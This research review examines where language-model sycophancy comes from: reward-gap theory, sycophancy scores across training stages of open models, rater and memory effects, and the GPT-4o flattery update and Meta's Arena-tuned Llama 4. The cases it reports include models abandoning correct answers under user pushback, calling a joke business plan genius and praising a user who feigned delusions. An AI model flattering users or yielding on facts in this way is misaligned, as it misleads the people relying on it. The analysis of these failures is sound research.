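Under light optimisation pressure, agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference the mean reward gap. They trace it to mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Their mixed-pair bias statistic, *B*, is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer:

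$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}\right]$$

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, *B* equals the mean reward gap.

Log-odds give much more weight to lopsided results than a count of wins does. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time on 85% of mixed pairs, and 5% of the time on the remaining 15%. Overall it wins 51.75% of comparisons. But a 60% win rate has log-odds of 0.405, while a 5% win rate has log-odds of −2.944, so

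$$B = 0.85 \times 0.405 - 0.15 \times 2.944 = -0.097$$

and light training makes the model agree less. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when agreement wins nearly every comparison.

The effect of heavier training depends on why those 15% of pairs are so lopsided. They may involve corrections so good that they beat any agreeing answer 95% of the time. If so, heavier training increasingly favours these corrections, and agreement falls from 30% to 11% at β = 1.

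Alternatively, 15% of the agreeing answers may be terrible. Training soon removes these and keeps the other agreeing answers, which raters prefer to corrections. Agreement then dips by less than a tenth of a percentage point and returns to 30% by β = 0.15. It reaches 35% at β = 1 and 73% at β = 5, a large increase that a developer relying on the negative statistic would not expect.

Real raters won't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the mean reward gap and *B* can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which *B* is 0.32 and the gap is −0.07. They also prove that a positive *B* guarantees a positive gap if the reward model fits the preferences closely enough. For example, if *B* is 0.405 and all actual and fitted preferences on mixed pairs are between 20% and 80%, an average fitting error below 6.5 percentage points is enough.

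### Measuring the gap in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often three public reward models favour agreement. The models had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and all were trained on human comparisons. The prompts used factual questions from the test set that Sharma and colleagues had built. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's position and 64 when told to put accuracy first.

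The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the model, and it was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. On most prompts the correcting answers scored higher, which fits the crowdworkers' general preference for the truth.

Shapira and colleagues then divided the prompts by which kind of answer had the higher average reward. They applied best-of-N to answers from a different model, which was not instructed to agree or correct. As N increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

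The best-of-N result partly follows from the method, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. Still, the gap measured on one model's staged answers predicted how selection would change another model's ordinary answers. The figure of 30% to 40% is less certain, because instructions to support the user also produce a more encouraging style, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have favoured that style as well as the agreement. In one sample prompt, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no error to correct.

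The experiment also didn't vary the amount of preference data, so the claim that more data would leave the gap in place rests on the theory. Shapira and colleagues accept that limited data and imperfect optimisation could change the effect in real systems.

### Who does the rating

If the bias comes from the raters, the choice of raters may matter more than their number. Some raters may prefer an agreeing answer because it seems kinder, even if they don't share the user's belief. Others may share the belief and think the answer is correct. That mistake should be most common when people rate answers to their own questions. Someone who asks why muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising probably believes that it does, and may give a correct answer a low rating.

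Suppose, for illustration, that people who hold a misconception prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. If 90% of the people who ask the question hold the misconception, they will choose agreement 75% of the time overall. If only 20% of independent raters hold it, they will choose agreement 40% of the time. A reward model trained on the askers' choices would then learn to favour agreement, while one trained on the raters' choices between the same two answers would learn to favour correction. Collecting more choices from either group would not change which answer the model learns to favour.

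Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that ratings from the person who wrote the prompt produce more sycophantic reward models than independent ratings do. If they are right, training on interaction data would tend to make reward models more sycophantic, because nearly all of it comes from people reacting to answers to their own questions. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that agreeable answers had a larger advantage in Arena votes than in a dataset designed to capture diverse values, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways to show whether the conjecture is right.

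Using independent raters would not fully remove the bias, since crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' test sometimes chose the agreeing answer even though the misconceptions were not their own. Independent raters may also know less about the subject. *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues that users know their own fields much better than hired annotators do. Users' ratings could therefore be more accurate on specialist questions but more biased where the user starts from a false belief. Having users and independent raters judge the same pairs of answers would help separate these effects.

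Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or other models, which might avoid the biases of human annotators. But AI raters can favour agreement too. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gemma, an open model from Google, judged answers using Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and a reward model was fitted to its choices. The principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, yet the reward model rewarded it.

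## How much of sycophancy comes from user preferences

If a preference for agreement makes models sycophantic, training a model on preferences should make it much more sycophantic. Researchers can't check this for most products, because companies release only the finished model. A few open projects also release checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In 2026 several groups measured sycophancy in these checkpoints. Some found most of it in place before preference training began, but one found that it more than doubled at that stage.

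### Sycophancy scores at each stage

The most direct case against blaming preferences is *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026). It covers three families of small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at four points: as base models (after pre-training only), after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and as released. Yang and colleagues used three tests:

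- In SycEval, the model answers maths and medical questions, and a simulated user argues for a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation. The score is the share of these attempts that turn a correct answer into a wrong one.
- In an opinion test by Ethan Perez and colleagues, a user describes their background and views, then asks the model to choose between two positions. The score is the share of clear answers that side with the user, so 50% is neutral.
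- In ELEPHANT, the model responds to personal problems and one-sided statements. Another language model judges whether it validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise.

| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
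| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every comparison, the fine-tuned checkpoint had at least 92% of the preference-trained checkpoint's score. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four were for OLMo 3. The largest rise after fine-tuning, 11.7 points on OLMo 3's opinion test, came after preference training, when the developers used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

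The 92% figure somewhat understates the role of preference training, because it counts everything the base model already did as an effect of fine-tuning. On the opinion test, Tülu 3's score rose 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training, and preference training accounted for 7.2 of those points, or 36%.

The averages also obscure some large changes. One part of ELEPHANT uses posts by people whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. After preference training, OLMo 3 validated 87.6% of these posters, up from 74.0%, and avoided direct guidance in 83.9% of its answers, up from 65.8%. But it accepted the poster's framing less often (70.5%, down from 87.7%). Of these three measures, only validation counts toward the average.

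Still, fine-tuning had by far the largest effect on how models give advice. According to the same judge, replies written by people validated the person asking for advice 19% of the time. The base models did so in 22% to 30% of their answers, or 37% to 47% of the coherent ones. After fine-tuning, the models did so in 65% to 84% of their answers.

### How hard a claim pushes and how firmly a model holds its answer

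In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that sycophancy covers two behaviours with different origins. A model may defer to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", or give up an answer after the user objects. They tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions were multiple-choice, so the researchers could read the probability of each option directly.

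Simply counting changed answers mixes up how strongly a claim influences a model and how firmly the model held its answer. Yao and colleagues separate the two by asking each question with and without the claim. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the model's own answer and that of the suggested one. The push is the amount by which the claim reduces the gap:

$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p(\text{own})}{p(\text{suggested})} - \log\frac{p(\text{own}\mid\text{claim})}{p(\text{suggested}\mid\text{claim})}$$

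A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the suggested wrong answer 20%, a gap of 1.1 in natural log probability. A push of 2 makes the wrong answer about 2.5 times as likely as the right one, so the model switches. If another model starts at 95% and 1%, the gap is about 4.6, and after the same push the right answer is still about 13 times as likely as the wrong one. The second model looks immune because its answer doesn't change, although the claim influenced both models equally.

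Post-training, which is all training after the base model, multiplied the typical lead of a model's top answer over the runner-up by two to twenty, depending on the model and dataset. Post-trained models therefore switched answers less often than their base models when the claim was in the prompt, even though the claim pushed them at least as strongly.

Every base model moved towards a suggested answer, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Much of this shift seems to come from the answer being mentioned rather than from deference, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" produced at least half as much push as a professor's endorsement of B. In base models, the professor's or the user's opinion added about one point of push to a bare mention, which multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by 2.7. In the released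 versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it added two to four points, multiplying the odds by 7 to 55. Deference to a claim seems to start in pre-training, but post-training made it much stronger in these three models.

The result was different when the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Released models dropped more than half of the answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of the ones they held most firmly. In the two model lines with a fine-tuned checkpoint, the tendency to drop correct answers was already present after fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every training stage.

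Naming an alternative was even more effective. Post-trained models adopted a wrong answer in 12% to 52% of cases when the user suggested it with the question, but in 61% to 100% when the user suggested it after the model had answered. For several models, it made almost no difference in the second situation how firm the original answer was.

The distinction helps explain why base models scored so high on SycEval. Its simulated users always name a wrong answer, half the time before the model has answered, so the score combines both behaviours. Llama 3.1, the base model for Tülu 3, gave in to 59% of SycEval's attempts. In Yao's conversations, it gave in about half the time when the user named an alternative.

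*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted how often misleading cues made a model switch from a correct answer to the wrong one the cue pointed to. It used seven kinds of cue, such as a suggested answer or incorrectly solved examples. Llama 3.1's base model switched 11 times, and its post-trained version about 5,950 times. Three other model families showed a similar contrast, but Qwen2.5's base model switched to the wrong answer more often than its post-trained one. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be because Qwen2.5's developers used earlier post-trained models to write some of its pre-training data.

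Yao and colleagues consider the two results compatible because their measure detects influence that a count of changed answers misses. But in their own tests, base models changed their answers more often than the post-trained versions when the claim was in the prompt, and four of the model families were the same in both studies. The studies used different prompts and cues, and Gupta's totals also depend on how many questions each model got right without a cue.

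### Yielding before post-training

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 lines of models through 741 checkpoints. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. They then compared how often models dropped the verdict after the user disagreed and after the user made a neutral remark, because models also drop answers without any pressure. At the end of its first pre-training stage, OLMo 3 7B abandoned 46% of the verdicts after the neutral remark.

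Most models already yielded to users before post-training, which then raised or lowered the rate, typically by about 11 points. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps, when the developers began adding instruction data late in pre-training. In Apertus, another open model, the effect stayed low until fine-tuning. A base model may therefore have learned from many examples of assistants answering users before its official fine-tuning, so its sycophancy doesn't necessarily come from ordinary text.

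Preference training had a clearer effect on which questions a model yielded on. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for the released Tülu 3 8B from earlier checkpoints, after accounting for the answers the released model dropped without pressure. Using the preference-trained checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, compared with 19% for a model produced from the same base by other training. For OLMo 3's instruction-following version, the figures were 53% with the fine-tuned checkpoint and 92% with the preference-trained one. Preference training can change which users get a wrong answer even when the average score stays flat.

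### Where the preferences came from

The stage studies test preference training but provide little evidence about what users want, because people did not supply the preference labels for the three model families that Yang and colleagues tested. In *Tulu 3* (2024), GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a GPT judge chose between some of the answers. Other pairs used an answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, as the preferred one and an answer from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected one. SmolLM3 used the Tülu 3 pairs and added others from the same two Qwen models.

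Human preferences may also have affected the fine-tuning stage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that leading commercial models, which had already undergone preference training, wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning examples. The examples for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 draw on WildChat's ChatGPT logs, and several of SmolLM3's datasets contain answers from Qwen3 32B. If raters or users taught those older models to agree, a new model could pick up the habit by imitating them. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers' choices of data matter more than people's preferences, but their evidence can't separate the two, because the stage at which sycophancy appears doesn't show who is responsible for it.

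The researchers also looked for sycophancy in the training data itself. In each model, they found a pattern of internal activity that separated agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, and they measured how strongly each training example produced it. Fine-tuning and preference examples had broadly similar average scores, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. This is weak evidence, because the measure seems to respond to other things too. The top-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were maths word problems, often about named people such as "Mr. Johnson", which contain no user opinion to agree with. In all three model families, preferred answers had higher average scores than rejected ones. In pairs of human-written Reddit replies, the one readers preferred scored higher only 52% to 53% of the time.

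In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that preference training can make a model sycophantic even when no judge favours agreement. They tested OLMo 3 7B on factual multiple-choice questions, with users objecting to its correct answers. The model gave in 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. They traced most of the rise to preference pairs containing answers from two Qwen models. The larger Qwen model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and OLMo 3 learned this difference from the pairs. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

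The answers looked harmless. Only about 6% showed any agreement with the user's position, and when exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time. The sycophancy was spread across the whole dataset in small amounts, and removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples didn't reduce it. Sycophancy also increased with the number of pairs, following a curve similar to that of how well the model learned the preferences. About 75,000 pairs, less than 30% of the dataset, were enough to produce the full effect.

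In the same test, Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic during preference training. Its preferred and rejected answers came from a large pool of models, so the two sets probably had more similar habits. When Blank and colleagues retrained it on answers from the two Qwen models, its sycophancy more than doubled.

Yang and colleagues had found that preference training raised OLMo 3's sycophancy on SycEval by only 3.3 points, compared with the 20 points that Blank and colleagues found on their test. SycEval's users pushed harder, naming another answer and often arguing for it, while Blank's mostly just said that the answer was wrong. That pressure overturned 60.5% of the fine-tuned model's correct answers even before preference training, which left less room for a further rise.

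### When agreement is the right answer

These tests differ in what they count as a failure. A model that sides with a user on a political question may have given a defensible answer, and validation can be appropriate when someone describes a painful experience. Huang and Cai count any change of verdict under pressure, including a change from wrong to right.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*. Sycophancy means flattery that aims to win someone's approval, but none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers that way. Researchers instead gave the model a persona to please, asked "Are you sure?", planted misleading words or images, or used another language model as the judge. When studies haven't measured people's perceptions, Batzner and colleagues recommend a narrower term such as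 "agreeableness bias". The stage studies from 2026 have the same weakness, since their scores come from language-model judges or from the probabilities of fixed answers. This matters for the argument about user preferences because a user who notices flattery may rate it lower.

At Meta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to count only unwarranted agreement. Their automated grader first judges whether the user's claim is valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify, and then how strongly the answer supports or challenges it. The grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples. This comparison checks the grader's accuracy, but doesn't show how ordinary users would see the same answers.

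They applied the grader to crowdworkers' choices in HH-RLHF, visitors' votes in Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a set of choices by annotators in five countries. For each set, they took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
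| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement was modest, and some of it was for agreement with true claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that people teach models to flatter them. The Arena votes fit that conclusion less well. Arena visitors favoured agreement more with invalid moral claims than with valid factual ones. Their preference also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while among crowdworkers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

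Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of pairs in both HH-RLHF and Arena. According to Shapira and colleagues' theorem, training can amplify even a preference this modest. Even a dataset with many valid claims could teach a reward model that agreement is good in general. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these datasets, so they don't know how much sycophancy each would produce.

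Arena votes are the closest of the three to interaction data because the voters wrote the prompts. But the voters saw two answers side by side, while someone giving a thumbs-up in an ordinary chat sees only one, so live ratings could favour agreement more strongly than Arena votes do. A direct test would be to train copies of one model, varying how much weight live ratings get in training, as Meta did with hearts, and measure sycophancy in each copy. The open checkpoints can't replace that test because they show only that models can become sycophantic without live user feedback, not how much more sycophancy such feedback would add.

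### Grading rubrics and user profiles

Developers can also encourage agreement through the instructions they write for automated judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, from a list of 3,602 because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for these values without mentioning sycophancy. Some rubrics still rewarded agreement. The one for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

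The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, using a judge that followed either one of these rubrics or one that emphasised the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the original rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for those trained with the opposite ones. The gap had grown from 0.34 points after ten steps to 2.95 points. Training with a neutral judge produced a rate of 37.89%, so emphasising the chosen values added about two points. The researchers had picked these values to find an effect, and 20 values chosen at random moved the rate in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric can cause sycophancy, but not how often this happens in practice.

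A model can become more sycophantic without further training. Many assistants have a memory feature that places a summary of the user, or parts of past conversations, before each new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama, on 3,298 messages written for invented users. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

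A profile of a different person had little effect, so the increase wasn't just a reaction to extra text. Long conversations about someone's life raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they came from a different person. A long series of unrelated science and coding questions lowered it by 1.45 points. The profile had less influence when a long conversation separated it from the question. After a conversation with the same user, adding the profile raised the rate by only 1.82 points, perhaps because much of the profile's information was already in the conversation.

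The profiles were synthetic and every message was designed to invite agreement, so these figures don't measure how often memory causes sycophancy in real products. But they show that adding memory to an assistant could make it more sycophantic, even if the developer doesn't change the model or collect new ratings.

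## Two releases tuned to user approval: GPT-4o and Llama 4

In April 2025, OpenAI and Meta each promoted a model that people had preferred in live comparisons. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. Meta advertised a high Chatbot Arena score for a version of Llama 4 that it never released.

### What OpenAI changed

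OpenAI often tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them into one update. The changes in the April update aimed to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had each looked beneficial individually, but had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, but didn't present them as the only cause.

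An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose training gives thumbs ratings a weight of *w* and the primary signal a weight of 1 − *w*. For one prompt, the primary signal scores a correcting answer one point above an agreeing answer, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer *a* points higher. The agreeing answer's overall lead is

$$wa - (1-w)$$

With *w* = 0.3 and *a* = 2, the lead is −0.1, so training favours the correction. Raising either *w* to 0.32 or *a* to 2.2 changes the lead to −0.04, so each change alone would pass a test. Making both changes raises the lead to +0.024, and training then favours agreement.

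OpenAI didn't disclose the real weights. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI shapes its models, so the April reward was probably an addition to earlier uses of ratings.

### How the update passed its tests

Before releasing a new version of a model, OpenAI runs it on fixed test sets for areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and experienced staff talk to it. The company then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

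The fixed tests and the A/B test both favoured the April update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had narrowed many candidates to a handful, and one version, called HH internally, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

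The A/B test wasn't an independent check on the new reward. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings, and it also uses thumbs ratings to compare versions, along with usage and choices between answers. If users tend to reward flattery, that tendency affects both the training and the test. Return visits, which take longer to measure than clicks, didn't reveal the problem either.

Expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific these warnings were. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI's release checks did not include a sycophancy test, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The testers therefore had only their impressions to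 weigh against good metrics. OpenAI released the model because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of the new behaviour. VentureBeat (2025) describes one in which ChatGPT called a joke plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. In another, a user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised the user's clarity and self-trust. The examples don't show how often the model gave such answers.

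Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. This reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday, the company began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly blamed "the last couple of" updates. The company didn't want to restore an even earlier version because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. If the extra thumbs reward first appeared in April, it can't have caused the sycophancy that users were already seeing in March.

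### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users found the new model cold, and protests spread under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days, then removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after two weeks' notice. Some users tried to build their own versions of it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

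Two studies examined what the protesters wrote on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from August 2025. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o, often as a friend or companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Yiwen Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and classified them with GPT-4o mini. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7% mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 30.6% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28.2% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Each post could count towards two reasons.

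These categories don't separate accurate answers from pleasant ones, so they can't show how much of what people missed was the model agreeing with them. The protesters were also defending a version of GPT-4o without the April update. They were a small, self-selected group, with Lai's posts coming from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270.

By January 2026, only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI (2026). More people probably preferred it than this figure suggests, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and, as Wu notes, ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive conversations even if the user had selected GPT-4o. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

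The protests show how much approval depends on which users a company listens to. In April the most vocal users complained about flattery, while in August another vocal group wanted GPT-4o back. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in an online discussion covered by VentureBeat that some people had liked the April version's outgoing style and many emoji. A single average hides these differences. If 70% of users slightly prefer one version and 30% strongly dislike it, that version easily wins a side-by-side test, because a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

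Approval also matters commercially, even when experts prefer the less popular model. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But in October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personalities. User approval can therefore change a model through product decisions, even if ratings have little weight in training.

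### The Llama 4 version that Meta didn't release

Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and, in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" on Chatbot Arena, then also known as LMArena. Many people noticed that Maverick behaved very differently there than elsewhere. As Lambert pointed out in *Llama 4*, on his site Interconnects, the version on Chatbot Arena was a different model that Meta had not released.

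The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version ranked second on the voting site and the released version ranked 32nd. The experimental version fell to fifth when the site turned on style control, which estimates and removes the effect of features such as length and formatting on the votes.

The site published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, whose answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted and often contained emoji. When Arena also corrected for emoji and emotional tone in a later analysis, the experimental Maverick dropped in rank, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose. Positive answers won more votes even when the analysis ignored formatting. Arena voters also tend to favour agreement, but this analysis covered only tone and style, so it doesn't show whether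 the experimental version was sycophantic.

The released Maverick's rank of 32nd doesn't mean it was a poor model, since many models had nearly equal scores and the site also ranked the older Qwen 2.5 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On an index that combines seven standard tests, it scored 49 points, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It did much worse on a test of long stories, answering 28.1% of questions correctly at 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these results are for the downloadable version. Outsiders couldn't run the same tests on the experimental version, so they couldn't tell whether tuning it for voters had made it less accurate.

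The site said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta replied that it tries out many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed the uneven quality on early problems with setting up the models. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the published results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

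LMArena changed its rules in May 2025 to allow only publicly available models on the main leaderboard (LMArena, 2025). Companies may still test several unreleased versions at once and receive a sample of the votes.

### Choosing the best of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to Llama 4 and could choose among them. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard.

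If a company tests several versions and publishes only the best score, part of that score is luck. Suppose N versions are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of *s*. The highest score will then exceed the true one on average by

$$s \cdot m_N$$

where *m*<sub>N</sub> is the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.5 for ten versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models would look about 20 points better than it is.

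Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objected that this gap was within the normal margin of error, but that is also why picking the higher score is misleading. Arena estimated that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

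New votes remove the luck, but one of the 27 versions will still stay ahead if voters really prefer it, for example for its cheerful, heavily formatted style. Picking the top version this way is best-of-N applied to whole models, with Arena's voters in place of the reward model. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private versions' scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained from testing 27 versions.

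### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer gains by training on Arena data. They fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of examples from Arena. The rest came from Cohere's collection of instruction, language, maths and coding data. Each copy trained for 1,300 steps on batches of 128, or about 166,000 examples, so adding Arena data meant using less of the other data.

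The researchers then ran two tests, Arena-Hard and MMLU. Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, and GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the knowledge score fell slightly. Most of the improvement came from the first 30 percentage points of Arena data, which added 19.2 points to the win rate, or 6.4 for every ten points of data. The next 40 added 7.2, or 1.8 for every ten. This fits diminishing returns, but three runs aren't enough to show the shape of the curve.

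Singh and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model learned what helps on Arena rather than becoming better in general. Part of the benefit may come from repeated prompts, since 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts in their sample of Arena traffic appeared again word for word in January 2025.

The evidence of a loss is weaker. The MMLU score was lowest with 30% Arena data and nearly recovered at 70%, so it didn't fall steadily as Arena data increased. MMLU also isn't a very sensitive test here, because a model acquires most of its general knowledge in pre-training. A flat score doesn't rule out improvements in writing, coding or following instructions, and Arena-Hard includes difficult problems from real users.

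Arena rejects the claim that its data can raise a model's performance on the site by 112%, the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. It points out that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an AI judge, not a measure of human votes. Singh and colleagues reply that Arena-Hard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings. But that correlation comes from comparing existing models and may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

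The experiment also used Arena data for supervised fine-tuning, not to train a reward model on votes or optimise a policy against one. It therefore shows that training on one group's requests can help with similar requests, but provides little evidence about what happens when a developer optimises for that group's approval.

### What the user signal contributed

OpenAI added user ratings to GPT-4o's training and then used similar measures to choose which version to release. Meta tuned a model for human preference, but its launch post doesn't explain how. Meta may have trained on votes, used another kind of preference data or aimed for a style that voters like. Both models did well on measures of user approval. More users preferred GPT-4o's update and came back daily, and Arena voters put the experimental Maverick near the top.

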